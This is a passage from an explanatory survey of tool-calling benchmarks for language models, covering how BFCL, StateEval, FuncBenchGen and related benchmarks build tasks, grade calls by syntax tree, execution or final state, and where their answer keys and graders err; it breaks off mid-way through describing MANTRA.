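Agarwal and colleagues wrote a more tolerant checker and regraded the answers of one model, GPT-5.3-chat.

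| Dataset | Entries | Score with BFCL's checker | Score with the revised checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn tasks | 2,351 | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.7% | 86.5% |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 44.0% | 88.5% |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17.4% | 82.3% |
| ConFETTI | 506 | 0.0% | 53.2% |

On BFCL's own tasks, the two checkers nearly agree. If the revised checker is always right, the original rejected 67 of about 2,039 correct answers (3.3%) and accepted 6 of about 312 wrong ones (1.9%). The much larger gaps on the other datasets show how much the original checker depends on keys and function descriptions written for it. For example, it crashed on any argument of the standard type "object" because BFCL's descriptions call that type "dict".

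The revised checker can make mistakes too. It accepts some differently worded text if a small neural network rates the two versions as similar enough. Both checkers also use the same answer keys, so comparing them can't reveal an error in a key.

### Running the call

Some of BFCL's original tasks came with working functions, so the grader could run the model's call. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, which adapts part of the benchmark for another evaluation system, includes one such task. A user asks for the chance of rolling exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a die that lands on six 60% of the time. The stored answer is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`, which returns about 0.0013, and the model's call has to return the same number.

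This check doesn't need a list of acceptable arguments. A model could instead count the rolls that are not sixes and call the function with `n=20, k=15, p=0.4`. That describes the same event and gives the same probability, though an exact comparison might still reject it over a rounding difference in the last digit. Syntax-tree matching would reject this call unless the answer key included it. But running the call can accept a wrong call that happens to return the right value.

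Checking a tool call by running it also requires functions that keep working. Some of the executable tasks used REST APIs, services that a program calls over the web. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024), a report on an IBM model, found the results in this category brittle because services were unavailable or limited the number of calls. The Gorilla project's release notes list an update to the expected results of the REST tasks.

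The current score no longer appears to include the executable tasks. EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, the documentation for a separate evaluation toolkit, lists two groups of syntax-tree tasks, one group that tests whether models recognise irrelevant functions, and one group of multi-turn tasks, but no executable group. The instructions for the March 2026 release of Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* describe summary scores for live, non-live and multi-turn tasks, but none for executable ones. The most likely reason is the work of keeping outside services and expected results up to date.

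It is hard to tell from published scores how often the syntax-tree and execution checks would agree on the same call, because BFCL applied them to different tasks. In June 2024, IBM's model scored 84.1% on the syntax-tree tasks and 86.5% on the executable ones. *ChatGLM* (2024) reports 59.3% and 70.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The executable tasks may have been easier, or the execution check less strict.

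Patil reports a strong correlation between Gorilla's syntax-tree measure and accuracy, but that result concerns calls to machine-learning libraries. In one of Patil's examples, the library call is correct but the code around it has a bug. Checking only the call would pass this answer, while running the whole program would expose the bug.

### Comparing the environment after the calls

In BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the user makes a series of requests and the model acts in a simulated environment, such as a file system, a messaging service or a trading account. In one conversation, the user asks the model to add Omega Industries to a watchlist and later to buy 150 shares at the market price. The model has to find the company's symbol, add it to the list, look up the current price ($457.23) and place the order.

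The grader runs the model's calls and the stored calls separately from the same starting point, and compares the two environments at the end of each turn. If the model sells instead of buying, orders 1,500 shares or makes up a price, the order in its account will differ from the expected one.

A second condition covers requests that change nothing. In one of the BFCL-style practice tasks that Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) wrote for *Forethought*, the model must search a report for any mention of revenue. Searching does not alter the report, so comparing files would not show whether the model did it. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the results of the model's calls must therefore include every result that the stored calls return. This prevents a model from passing such a task by doing nothing, which is possible in many of τ-bench's airline tasks.

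The grader does not compare calls, so a model can still pass a turn if it makes a mistake and corrects it within that turn. Agarwal and colleagues tested eight models and found that between 12% and 45% of each model's correct turns included at least one failed call. Their setup forced most of the models to keep making calls until they reached a limit, which may have inflated these figures. Kimi-K2.5, which could stop when it was finished, still had a failed call in 17.5% of its correct turns. A grader that required the stored sequence of calls would have rejected every turn with a failed call.

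Comparing environments can also be too strict. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review the complete records of 200 BFCL V4 tasks attempted by MiniMax-M2.7. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 40. In a set of 50 multi-turn tasks, the grader marked 25 as failed, 20 of them because the environments did not match. Some mismatches were real failures in which the model had skipped a required action, but others came from differences in punctuation or in details unrelated to the request. The grader had also ended some conversations before the model could correct an earlier mistake.

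That 20% disagreement rate is far higher than the rate of about 3% between the two syntax-tree checkers. The human reviewers could notice faults in the stored answers, which both checkers treated as correct, and their sample included multi-turn tasks. But the audit covers only one model, and the same paper promotes a competing benchmark, Tool-Veritas, for which it reports 95.5% agreement with experts.

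### Where the tasks come from and what models score

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) combined functions and requests curated by experts with others contributed by users. It included tasks in which none of the available functions could answer the request and the model should make no call. The benchmark had about 2,000 test cases in mid-2024, according to *APIGen* (2024).

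Version 2, released in August 2024, added functions and prompts contributed by users. Salesforce, which later worked with the Berkeley team on an audio version, says that hobbyists and companies supplied thousands of them. BFCL calls these tasks "live" because of where the data came from, and the grader checks the calls by syntax tree without running them. *Notation Matters* (2026) left these tasks out in the mistaken belief that they depend on public services whose responses change.

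Version 3 introduced the multi-turn tasks in September 2024. In July 2025, version 4 added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to the format of instructions. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* divides the benchmark into 22 subsets.

Patil and colleagues found that the best models did very well on single calls but struggled with memory, long tasks and deciding what to do next. Agarwal and colleagues' results from May 2026 show a milder version of the same pattern. GPT-5.3-chat scored 84.1% on single-turn tasks with BFCL's own checker. On a sample of 150 turns from multi-turn tasks, the best of the eight models, GPT-5.4, scored 77.3%.

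The multi-turn figure is not comparable with an official BFCL score. Agarwal and colleagues began every turn from the correct state, so an early mistake could not affect later turns, whereas BFCL requires a model to pass every turn of a conversation. If a model had a 77.3% chance of passing each turn, independent of the others, it would complete only about 36% of four-turn conversations. However, a fault in rebuilding the file system lowered the scores by making every model fail 98 of the 745 long-context turns before it made a call.

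### When syntax-tree matching is worth its cost

The main advantage of syntax-tree matching is that it needs only a description of the function and an answer key, so nobody has to run the function. Patil and colleagues say this lets BFCL cover thousands of functions. Agarwal and colleagues used it for the same reason on their 155,611 entries, many of which involve private services they could not call.

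The check is also cheap to run and deterministic, so the same answer always gets the same grade. When nobody can run the calls, the usual alternative is to have a language model judge them. Agarwal and colleagues tried this and found it expensive and inconsistent, and the judge often accepted calls with a slightly wrong argument.

Scores can be unstable on LiveMCPBench, a tool-use benchmark that relies on a language-model judge. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same model on its 95 tasks 23 times, and the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of this spread came from the model, which behaved differently between runs. But the judging system also wrote new criteria for each task every time, so it could judge identical answers by different standards.

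A deterministic grader can still be consistently wrong. Someone has to list every acceptable value in advance, and if they miss one, the grader will reject that correct answer every time, so repeating the test won't reveal the mistake. The Gorilla release notes show that BFCL's developers have had to correct its lists of accepted answers more than once. Listing acceptable values is manageable for numbers, names and fixed options, but much harder for free text such as the body of an email, where no list could cover every good answer.

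Sometimes the request doesn't determine the value. In ConFETTI, a user might ask to fly on 25 December without giving a year, so a model could not infer the 2023 in the stored call. Agarwal and colleagues added missing information to 86 of the 506 conversations, in all but one case to clarify a date. Listing more years in the key instead would have made the grader accept flights in the wrong year.

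Syntax-tree matching therefore suits short calls with well-defined arguments, especially when the function is private, costly or dangerous to run. For longer tasks, comparing the resulting state is better if a reliable simulation exists, because it allows different routes to the same outcome. The simulation's builders still have to decide which parts of the state matter.

### Do tool-use benchmarks rely on string matching?

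BFCL mostly does not grade calls by string matching, though critics often say that tool-use benchmarks do. Its syntax-tree check ignores differences in layout and argument order, and its multi-turn check does not compare the wording of calls.

The criticism is partly right about individual values. After parsing a call, BFCL still compares each string in the arguments with a list of accepted strings, so "15 June" fails if the answer key has only "15th June". Version 4's web-search tasks may depend more on text comparison because they end in an answer to a question rather than a call.

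Other benchmarks compare text in the model's final message. τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, includes a task in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of the others. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe an agent that made all the right changes and correctly answered $708. It failed because the grader searched its reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. A more flexible text comparison would still have failed the agent, because the stored amount was wrong.

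## StateGen: tasks generated from programs that already run

When someone writes the request first and works out the answer afterwards, the answer key can be wrong, as with the flight total in τ²-Bench. Program-first construction reverses the order. The makers run a working program, record what it does, and then describe it in words for the model under test.

The same reversal works in arithmetic. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can multiply two primes, give the product as the problem and keep the factors as the answer key.

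Huang, Song and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* to build StateGen, which generates coding tasks that need a series of function calls, with later calls often depending on earlier ones. They then used StateGen to make StateEval, a benchmark of 120 tasks. StateGen runs every program it keeps, unlike TaskBench, which also starts from sampled tools.

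### Building a sequence that runs

Functions picked at random rarely make a working program. Reading a database record fails if no earlier call has created it, and many mathematical operations fail if their inputs have the wrong size.

StateGen avoids such failures with a state machine, which describes a system as a set of states and the moves that lead from one to another. A state here covers everything a program has to work with at a given moment, including its own variables and any records in a remote database. Each function call is a move, which Huang and colleagues write as

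o : S × P → S

where S is the set of possible states and P is the set of possible parameters. The call o takes the present state and some parameters and produces a new state. If t calls in turn change one item, its final value is oₜ(…o₂(o₁(s₀))), where s₀ is its value at the start.

Suppose a program holds a tensor (a grid of numbers) with 4 rows and 6 columns. A linear layer that takes 6 inputs and gives 3 outputs can process it, and the result has 4 rows and 3 columns. The state machine records the new shape. StateGen will not apply the same layer to that result, because the layer takes 6 inputs, but a layer that takes 3 inputs would work.

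StateGen builds a sequence of calls, called a trace, in five steps.

1. It creates random starting variables.
2. It lists the functions that could run in the present state.
3. It chooses one of them, with valid parameters.
4. It updates the state.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the trace is long enough. StateEval's traces have five calls.

StateGen solves the constraints for only the next call, which takes much less computation than working out every possible sequence in advance. RESTler, a tool that looks for bugs in web services, also extends its sequences one call at a time, but StateGen takes the service's behaviour as given and tests the model.

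### Favouring pairs that have not come up yet

Purely random choices would repeat some combinations many times and miss others. StateGen therefore counts pairs of dependent calls. For each function it might call next, it looks at the data the function would use and finds the calls that last changed that data. If a program creates a record, reads it and then updates it, the update depends on the creation, because reading the record changed nothing. The pair is create–update, even though the read came in between. (The paper's pseudocode is simpler and pairs each call with the one immediately before it.)

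If a possible call would form a pair that StateGen has never used, StateGen takes that call first. Otherwise it chooses at random, and the chance of each call is proportional to

1/(count + ε)

where the count is how often its pair has already occurred and ε is a small constant. Suppose there are two options, one whose pair has occurred once and one whose pair has occurred three times. Their weights are about 1 and 1/3, so StateGen picks the rarer pair about 75% of the time and the commoner one about 25%. If it picks the rarer pair, the counts become 2 and 3, and the odds the next time are 60% to 40%. The preference fades as the counts even out. The constant prevents division by zero and barely affects these odds.

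This kind of weighting comes from fuzzing, which means testing software with many automatically generated inputs. Fuzzers use it to spend more effort on parts of a program they have rarely reached.

### Adding a branch and collecting the results

A trace is a working program, but it always does the same things in the same order. StateGen adds one if-else branch to some programs to make them more like ordinary code. It picks a random point in the trace and copies the generator at that point. The original generator finishes the trace to make the "if" branch, and the copy generates a different ending for the "else" branch. The copy inherits the pair counts, so it favours combinations that the "if" branch did not use.

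For the branch condition, StateGen tests whether the most recently created variable equals the value it has at that point, so the program follows the "if" branch when it first runs. StateGen stores the comparison value in a variable at the top of the program. Changing that variable later sends the program into the "else" branch, so the grader can test both branches.

Some calls return a value that the rest of the program never uses. StateGen collects these values in a variable named `RESULT`, which the grader also checks. Otherwise a model could skip a call whose only effect was to return a value, and the grader would not detect the omission.

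### Turning the program into an instruction

Two language-model agents then turn the program into a written description. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for both. The writer agent receives the starting variables and the program and describes, mostly step by step, what the program does. The description must be precise enough to reproduce the program from, sound like a developer's request to a language model, and leave out inessential details.

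The reviewer agent can accept the description, send it back with suggestions, or declare that no natural description of the program is possible. The exchange lasts at most three rounds. The model under test receives the description, the starting variables and the documentation for the functions, but not the program.

The requirements conflict. A description that leaves no doubt about any step is nearly the program itself, so a model could pass by translating it into code sentence by sentence. A looser description tests more planning but may have several reasonable readings, only one of which matches the recorded results.

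### One task from trace to grade

The following example is invented, and its function names are simplified, but it follows StateGen's rules. It uses a service that stores short texts.

```python
first_text = "lung"
second_text = "skin"
expected_text = "lung"

first_id = create(first_text)
found = read(first_id)
if found == expected_text:
    update(first_id, second_text)
    latest = read(first_id)
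    delete(first_id)
else:
    delete(first_id)
    second_id = create(second_text)
    latest = read(second_id)
RESULT = latest
```

The program contains eight calls, but any single run makes five of them. A writer agent might describe it like this:

> Save the first text as a new record and read it back. If it matches the expected text, change the record to the second text, read it again and then delete it. If it doesn't match, delete the record, save the second text as a new record and read that. Store the last text you read in RESULT.

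StateGen runs the program twice to get the oracle. The first run leaves the database empty, with `RESULT` equal to "skin". For the second run, StateGen changes `expected_text` to another value, such as "liver". The program now takes the "else" branch and leaves one record, "skin", in the database, and `RESULT` is again "skin".

The grader runs the model's program under the same two conditions. These are some possible outcomes:

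| Model's program | First run | Second run | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the same with different variable names | Matches | Matches | Pass |
| Forgets to update the record | `RESULT` is "lung" | Matches | Fail |
| Ignores the condition and always updates | Matches | The database is empty | Fail |
| Deletes the record before the final read | The read finds nothing | Matches | Fail |

Both parts of the oracle are necessary here. In the first run, the database is empty at the start and at the end, so only `RESULT` can show that the model missed the update. In the second run, `RESULT` is "skin" whether or not the model followed the condition, so the mistake is visible only in the database.

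The comparison still allows shortcuts. A program could pass both runs by setting `RESULT` directly to the second text, creating a record only when the first text differs from the expected one, and skipping all the other calls. That may be acceptable if the user only cares about the outcome, but passing this way does not show that the model can manage the sequence of calls in the request.

### What the grader compares in each setting

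StateEval has three settings:

| Setting | Functions | Where the program runs | What the grader compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session service | 5, for managing user sessions on cBioPortal, a cancer research site | The real service and its database, installed locally | All the records in the database |
| Tensor operations | 6 from the machine-learning library PyTorch: 4 rearrange tensors and 2 do calculations | PyTorch, with fixed starting tensors | The shapes and values of the tensors |
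| Speech tools | 6 from the company ElevenLabs, including text-to-speech, transcription and phone calls | A local simulation | The changes that the simulation records |

The speech tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting language models to outside software.

The state machine already predicts how each program will end, but the program still needs to run because some values, such as the identifier that a database gives to a new record, do not exist until then. The state machine may also differ in small ways from the real software, since people wrote it from the documentation. In the session and tensor settings, the real software's result overrides the state machine's prediction wherever the two differ.

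In the speech setting, the oracle is not checked against a real service. Huang and colleagues changed both the functions and their documentation to fit the simulation. This keeps the test consistent and avoids the unreliable outside services that caused problems for the Berkeley leaderboard's executable tasks, but a program that passes in the simulation might still fail with ElevenLabs' service.

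### How varied the programs are

To measure variety, Huang and colleagues count which functions directly follow one another. They call the measure adjacent transition coverage:

ATC = number of different adjacent pairs / M²

where M is the number of functions. With five functions there are 25 ordered pairs, including each function followed by itself. A trace of five calls has only four adjacent pairs, so it can cover at most 4 of the 25, or 16%. It would take at least seven such traces to cover all of them. With six functions there are 36 pairs, and covering them would take at least nine traces.

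Adjacent pairs differ from the dependent pairs that guide StateGen's sampling, because two neighbouring calls need not share any data. But adjacent pairs can be counted without running a program, which was useful because one of the compared methods often produced programs that did not run.

The comparison covered StateGen, StateGen without the counting rule, and GPT-4.1 working alone. GPT-4.1 read the documentation and wrote 40 programs for each setting, under the same limits on calls and branches. StateGen's coverage rose fastest, and in the session service it reached pairs that the version without the rule missed. GPT-4.1 covered far fewer pairs than either version of StateGen. Many of its programs also needed repairs because they used wrongly defined variables, called functions incorrectly, or gave different results from one run to the next.

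The result supports generating programs with a sampler, but is weaker evidence for the counting rule. StateGen without the rule also beat GPT-4.1, so part of the advantage comes from choosing among valid calls at random. GPT-4.1 also had no help in avoiding repetition, and a prompt that listed the pairs still missing might have narrowed the gap.

Full coverage would also leave gaps, because ATC doesn't measure parameters, patterns longer than a pair, or any function the researchers left out. A set of programs could cover all 36 pairs of the chosen PyTorch functions without using any other function in the library.

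### Longer programs with more dependencies

Huang and colleagues also compared StateEval's tasks with those of four earlier benchmarks, including DS-1000, which has 1,000 data-science problems from the question site Stack Overflow, and BigCodeBench, which tests whether models can combine functions from many libraries. The table gives averages per task, with lengths in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

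| | HumanEval | DS-1000 | BigCodeBench | Berkeley leaderboard (140 tasks) | StateEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction length | 131 | 282 | 145 | 77 | 717 |
| Length of reference code | 54 | 42 | 112 | 44 | 442 |
| Function calls | 0.18 | 2.07 | 3.68 | 2.50 | 7.16 |
| Longest chain of dependent calls | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Variables shared between calls | 0.05 | 1.17 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 5.03 |

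StateEval differs most clearly from the other benchmarks in its dependent calls, since one call in those benchmarks seldom uses the output of another. A StateEval program might rearrange a tensor, pass it through a linear layer and rearrange the output, so a mistake in the first call can spoil the other two.

Two of the comparisons favor StateEval. Its average of 7.16 calls counts both branches of a program, although any single run makes only five. The zeros for the Berkeley leaderboard come from 140 tasks in categories where the calls are independent of one another. The comparison excluded the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, which do have dependencies.

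### What models scored in mid-2025

Huang and colleagues tested five models, giving each one attempt per task. The scores date from July 2025.

| Model | Session service | Tensor operations | Speech tools | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35% | 78% | 55% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 70% | 40% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 22% | 55% | 28% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25% | 32% | 45% | 34% |
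| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 22% | 30% | 22% | 25% |

Each setting has only 40 tasks, so one task is worth 2.5 percentage points. GPT-4.1 solved 67 of the 120 tasks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 65%. GPT-4.1 nano beat Llama 4 Scout by one task, but the paper's text wrongly describes GPT-4.1 nano as slightly behind.

GPT-4.1, which finished first in the test, may also have had an advantage because it wrote and reviewed the instructions. A model may find its own phrasing easier to interpret, and the paper has no comparison that would rule this out. Having a different model describe the same programs would be a simple check.

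The paper divides failures into three types. A syntax error means that the code is not valid and cannot start. An execution error means that it starts but crashes. A result error means that it runs to the end and leaves the wrong result. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Syntax errors | Execution errors | Result errors | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 19 | 32 | 53 |
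| All five models | 26 | 151 | 189 | 366 |

More than half of the failing programs ran without crashing. A grader that checked only whether the code ran would have given GPT-4.1 a score of 82–83% instead of 56%. Comparing the resulting state accounted for most of that difference.

The type of failure depends heavily on the setting. The speech tools accept almost any input, so a wrong voice or parameter usually shows up only in the final comparison. PyTorch is much stricter about tensor shapes. In the tensor tasks, 27 of Qwen2.5-Coder's 28 failures were crashes, whereas 6 of GPT-4.1's 9 were wrong results. In the session service, the models' code often tried to use records that did not exist and then crashed on the empty response.

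No newer StateEval scores seem to have appeared, and the 2025 results are a poor guide to current models. *LiveMCP-101* (2025), a benchmark of difficult requests that agents handle with MCP tools, gives an idea of how quickly the field moved. GPT-5 completed about 58% of its tasks and GPT-4.1 about 36%, averaged over three runs. A language model graded the answers, but GPT-5's score changed by only about one point when different models did the grading.

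Better models still make basic errors when they write programs for unfamiliar tools. *MCPGen* (2026) sorted 743 failures of model-written programs that call MCP tools. About 32% were errors in using the MCP framework, such as arguments of the wrong type, and about 25% were syntax errors or failed imports. Syntax and import errors made up 33% of GPT-5.2's failures, while syntax errors alone made up 4% of GPT-4.1's failures on StateEval. This suggests that StateEval's mix of errors would not carry over to other tool-calling programs, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is worse at syntax, because the categories differ.

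### Where the errors go

Writing the program first removes one important source of error. EvalPlus had to correct HumanEval solutions that did not solve the problems they were written for. A StateGen program is not written to solve an existing problem, so whatever it does when it runs is correct by definition.

However, the model gets a description instead of the program, so the oracle is right for the task only if the two agree. Suppose the writer agent left out "read it again" in the invented example. A model that followed the instruction exactly would store "lung" in `RESULT`, because that was the last text it had read, and the grader would reject it. The error would look like the model's fault, and rerunning the reference program would not expose it.

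Some of the result errors in the table above may therefore come from faulty instructions. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur found many of EDIT-Bench's faults by examining problems that no model had solved, and the same method would be sensible for auditing StateEval.

The agents' own review did not catch every bad description. StateGen made 60 programs for each setting, and three of the researchers read all 180 programs with their instructions. They rejected 27, or 15%: seven from the session service, 12 from the tensor operations and eight from the speech tools. They then randomly chose 40 of the remaining tasks in each setting.

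Some of the rejected instructions were ambiguous or unnatural. Others stated the variables' starting values instead of just naming the variables, which can lead the grader to wrongly reject a program. A model may copy a starting value into its code, and when the grader changes the variable to test the other branch, the copied value stays the same and the program takes the wrong path.

The faults that the researchers missed probably had a limited effect on the scores. If six of the 120 tasks still had instructions that made a correct answer fail, GPT-4.1's score on the other 114 would be 59% instead of 56%. But more tasks would be faulty if the programs were longer. If each step independently had a 3% chance of being mistranslated, about 14% of five-step tasks and about 26% of ten-step tasks would contain an error.

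*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) avoids translation errors by not requiring translation. It gives the model the Python code of a small service, such as a bank ledger or a shopping cart, and a record of earlier calls and responses. It then shows the model a change to the code or the stored data and asks it to predict the responses to 40 further calls. The correct answers come from running the changed service. The benchmark has 255 of these scenarios.

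In one example, a single edit makes a rate limiter, which restricts how often users can call a service, reject any request for an amount of 1. Three of the later calls fail directly, and three others succeed but return different counts because the rejected requests were not counted. A model can predict these counts only by tracking the state from call to call.

When the prompt included the correct responses to earlier calls, four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, correctly predicted 54% to 62% of the responses that the change affected. Without those earlier responses, they correctly predicted 23% to 33%. The change doesn't affect most responses, so a predictor that ignored it would be right on 75.7% of all calls, more than any of the four models. Zhang therefore bases the main score only on the affected responses.

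Asking a model to predict a service's responses requires no written request, so there is no wording to get wrong. But predicting responses is only part of what a programmer or agent does. It is also harder in one respect than writing a StateEval program, because the model has to work out values that the program's variables would carry from one call to the next.

*EvolveScaler* (2026) keeps the translation step. It runs state machines, turns the resulting changes into text, and asks questions about it. For every model whose errors it reports, the largest group of errors, about half, came from choosing the wrong changes or combining them incorrectly. These errors resemble the ones StateEval is designed to provoke, though in EvolveScaler the models read about the changes instead of writing code that makes them.

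### How much of the work is automatic

Before StateGen can generate anything, someone has to read the documentation for each function and write down what the function requires and what it changes. Huang and colleagues describe this modelling as labour-intensive and suggest that language models could take it over. The core of StateGen is about 7,800 lines of Python.

Once a state machine exists, generating another thousand programs takes almost no extra work, but their instructions would still need checking, and at the rejection rate so far about 150 would be unfit. This helps explain why an automatic generator produced a benchmark of 120 tasks, fewer than the 164 hand-written ones in HumanEval.

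*APIFlow-Bench*, a larger generated benchmark of this kind, has 467 tasks that use web services. It comes from Postman, a company that makes software for API developers. In 226 of the tasks, the model has to complete a chain of dependent steps. Fixed programs check the outcomes, so grading does not rely on a language model's judgement.

Automatic generation also gives some protection against contamination. StateEval's programs were new when the models were tested, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. If the published tasks leak into training data, StateGen can make new ones, although models may already know the functions those tasks use. Huang and colleagues suggest that models did better with tensors because there are many PyTorch examples online and little has been written about the session service.

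### Whether anyone would ask for these programs

StateGen chooses calls because they are possible and rare in combination, without regard to any purpose, so a naturally worded task can still be a strange request. The invented example above creates a record, changes it, reads it and deletes it, and it is hard to think of a user who would want that. Huang and colleagues call the tasks realistic. The functions are real, and the researchers removed instructions that sounded unnatural, but neither ensures that a user would make the request.

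The sampling rule makes this worse. Developers use some combinations of functions constantly and others hardly ever, but StateGen deliberately samples them more evenly. This helps find weaknesses, since unusual combinations tend to involve untested behaviour, but it gives rare combinations too much weight for estimating how often a model will succeed at everyday work. The paper does not compare its tasks with a sample of real requests or real code, so how much this distorts the estimate is unknown.

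A model that gets each call right 89% of the time, with independent errors, will complete only 56% of five-call traces, which is also GPT-4.1's score. Adding calls would lower the score further even if the extra steps had nothing to do with what users need. Length doesn't explain the differences within StateEval, because every trace has five calls, yet GPT-4.1 solved more than twice as many tensor tasks as session tasks.

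## FuncBenchGen, MANTRA and Live API-Bench: tool tasks generated from graphs, rules and databases

StateGen gets its answers by running a program, and errors arise when a language model describes that program in words. Three other generators of tool-use tasks get their answers differently. FuncBenchGen, presented in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025), creates artificial functions and sets their return values in advance. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) translates written manuals into formal rules. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) starts from questions that people had already written about real databases.

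| Generator | Starting point | Source of the correct answer | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuncBenchGen | A random graph | A number chosen by the generator | The model's final number |
| MANTRA | A manual and a list of tools | Rules that a language model extracted and a solver cross-checked | The sequence of tool calls |
| Live API-Bench | Questions with database queries | The output of the original query | The final result |

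### A four-function puzzle

A FuncBenchGen task gives the model some functions, one or more known values and the name of a variable to find. Each function returns one value, which other functions may need as input. A hidden directed acyclic graph records these dependencies. Its arrows never form a loop, so there is always a workable order for calling the functions.

The following example is invented and uses simplified labels. The model knows that `mfmjsy` is 731 and has to find `bujxye`.

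| Function | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| `func_yep` | `mfmjsy` | A value of type A |
| `func_ayj` | A value of type A | A value of type B |
| `func_rok` | A value of type A | A value of type C |
| `func_tul` | A value of type B and a value of type C | `bujxye` |

The easiest way to solve it is to work backwards. `func_tul` needs a B and a C. `func_ayj` supplies the B and `func_rok` the C, but both need an A, which comes from `func_yep`. The model can therefore make these calls:

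```
func_yep(731)       returns 204
func_ayj(204)       returns 918
func_rok(204)       returns 377
func_tul(918, 377)  returns 562
```

The answer is 562. The two middle calls can swap places, so 2 of the 24 possible orders work.

The generator gives every variable a random three-digit value, which a function looks up rather than calculates. The function returns this value only if it receives exactly the right inputs. Otherwise it returns a random wrong number with no error message, so the model may have no reason to doubt it. For example, if the model passed 204 to `func_tul` instead of 918, it might get 845.

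This makes grading almost error-free. The generator set 562 itself, so no reference solution can be faulty, and a random guess succeeds only about once in 900 attempts. The function descriptions come from a fixed template, which avoids the ambiguous instructions found in StateGen.

### Setting the difficulty

FuncBenchGen's users set the difficulty of tasks before generating them. They choose the number of required functions, the depth (the number of links in the graph's longest path, which is 2 in the example) and the number of distractors, which are functions the solution doesn't need. The makers of mined or hand-curated benchmarks usually learn how hard a task is after collecting it, and hard tasks tend to differ from easy ones in several ways at once.

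Distractors can be connected or disconnected. In the example, a function that takes a value of type B and returns one of type E would be a connected distractor. The model could call it with a correct input, but the result would be useless. A disconnected distractor takes types that no required function produces.

Maekawa and colleagues tested seven models with different depths and numbers of distractors. The table shows average success rates for five of them.

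| Model | 5 required functions | 10 required functions | 20 required functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Some decline is unsurprising, since more calls give a model more chances to make a mistake. The results for depth are more informative. On tasks that all required ten functions, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% at depth 1, where nine functions feed directly into the tenth, but fewer than 30% at depths of 4 to 8. If calls succeeded independently, reliability would have fallen from about 99% per call to 89% or less.

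When the number of functions is fixed, a large change in depth also changes how the graph branches, so this comparison varies both. GPT-5 did slightly better at depths 8 and 9, where the graph is almost or exactly a single chain, than at depths 5 to 7, where it has more branches. Branching therefore seems to add difficulty of its own.

For most models, connected distractors lowered scores the most. Disconnected ones had mixed effects, and GPT-5 did better with them than with no distractors. Maekawa and colleagues suggest that the extra functions may have made GPT-5 more careful. The improvement could also be due to chance, because some of these averages come from few tasks. For example, GPT-5's score of 28.9% with ten required functions and no distractors comes from only 45 tasks.

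### Repeating what the model already knows

FuncBenchGen records every call, so it can also show where a solution went wrong. Between 67% and 81% of each model's errors came from using a value it had not yet obtained, and nearly all the others came from using a wrong value. Models almost never called a nonexistent function or supplied the wrong number of inputs.

Maekawa and colleagues then made each function's response repeat all the values the model had found so far, including wrong ones. GPT-5's success rate on tasks with five required functions and connected distractors rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. The percentages are consistent with a rise from 50 to 65 tasks out of 80, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

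The repeated list contains nothing new, so GPT-5 must have failed many of the original tasks by losing track of values it had already seen. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse. A tool-use score can therefore depend heavily on how the tools format their responses, and the effect may vary by model.

### Why new tasks resist contamination

FuncBenchGen creates the functions, values and graph at the time of the test, so the answers did not exist when the model was trained and an agent can't find them on the web during the test. Leaked tasks are not a problem, because the next set has different names, numbers and dependencies. Unlike StateGen's replacement tasks, the new set needs no human check of its instructions.

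This protects against memorised answers, but the generator's code is public, so a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles. That training would raise the model's score, which might then overstate how well it handles ordinary tools.

New tasks also make models harder to compare, because if two models receive different random graphs, one may get an easier set. Testing every model on the same new set at the same time solves this, but whenever a new model is added, testers must either retest all the old ones or reuse tasks that are no longer new.

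### Turning a manual into rules

Many agents have to follow a procedure as well as reach the right result. For example, a company might require a stock check before anyone orders a monitor. Like other lookups, this check doesn't change the database, so comparing databases at the end wouldn't reveal that an agent had skipped it.

MANTRA grades the sequence of calls instead. It builds a task in five steps, with GPT-5.4 as the language model in the published experiments.

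1. A program divides the manual into sections and samples a few of them, favouring those that earlier tasks have not used.
2. The language model writes a request and sets the facts of the case, such as whether the monitor is in stock.
3. It writes checks for the agent's calls. A check can require a call, forbid one, or require calls to come in a certain order.
4. Separately, it translates the same sections into a formal model of the procedure. For each tool, this model states what must be true before a call and what becomes true afterwards.
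5. A solver searches for sequences of calls on which the checks and the formal model disagree. The language model then judges which of them is wrong and proposes a repair.

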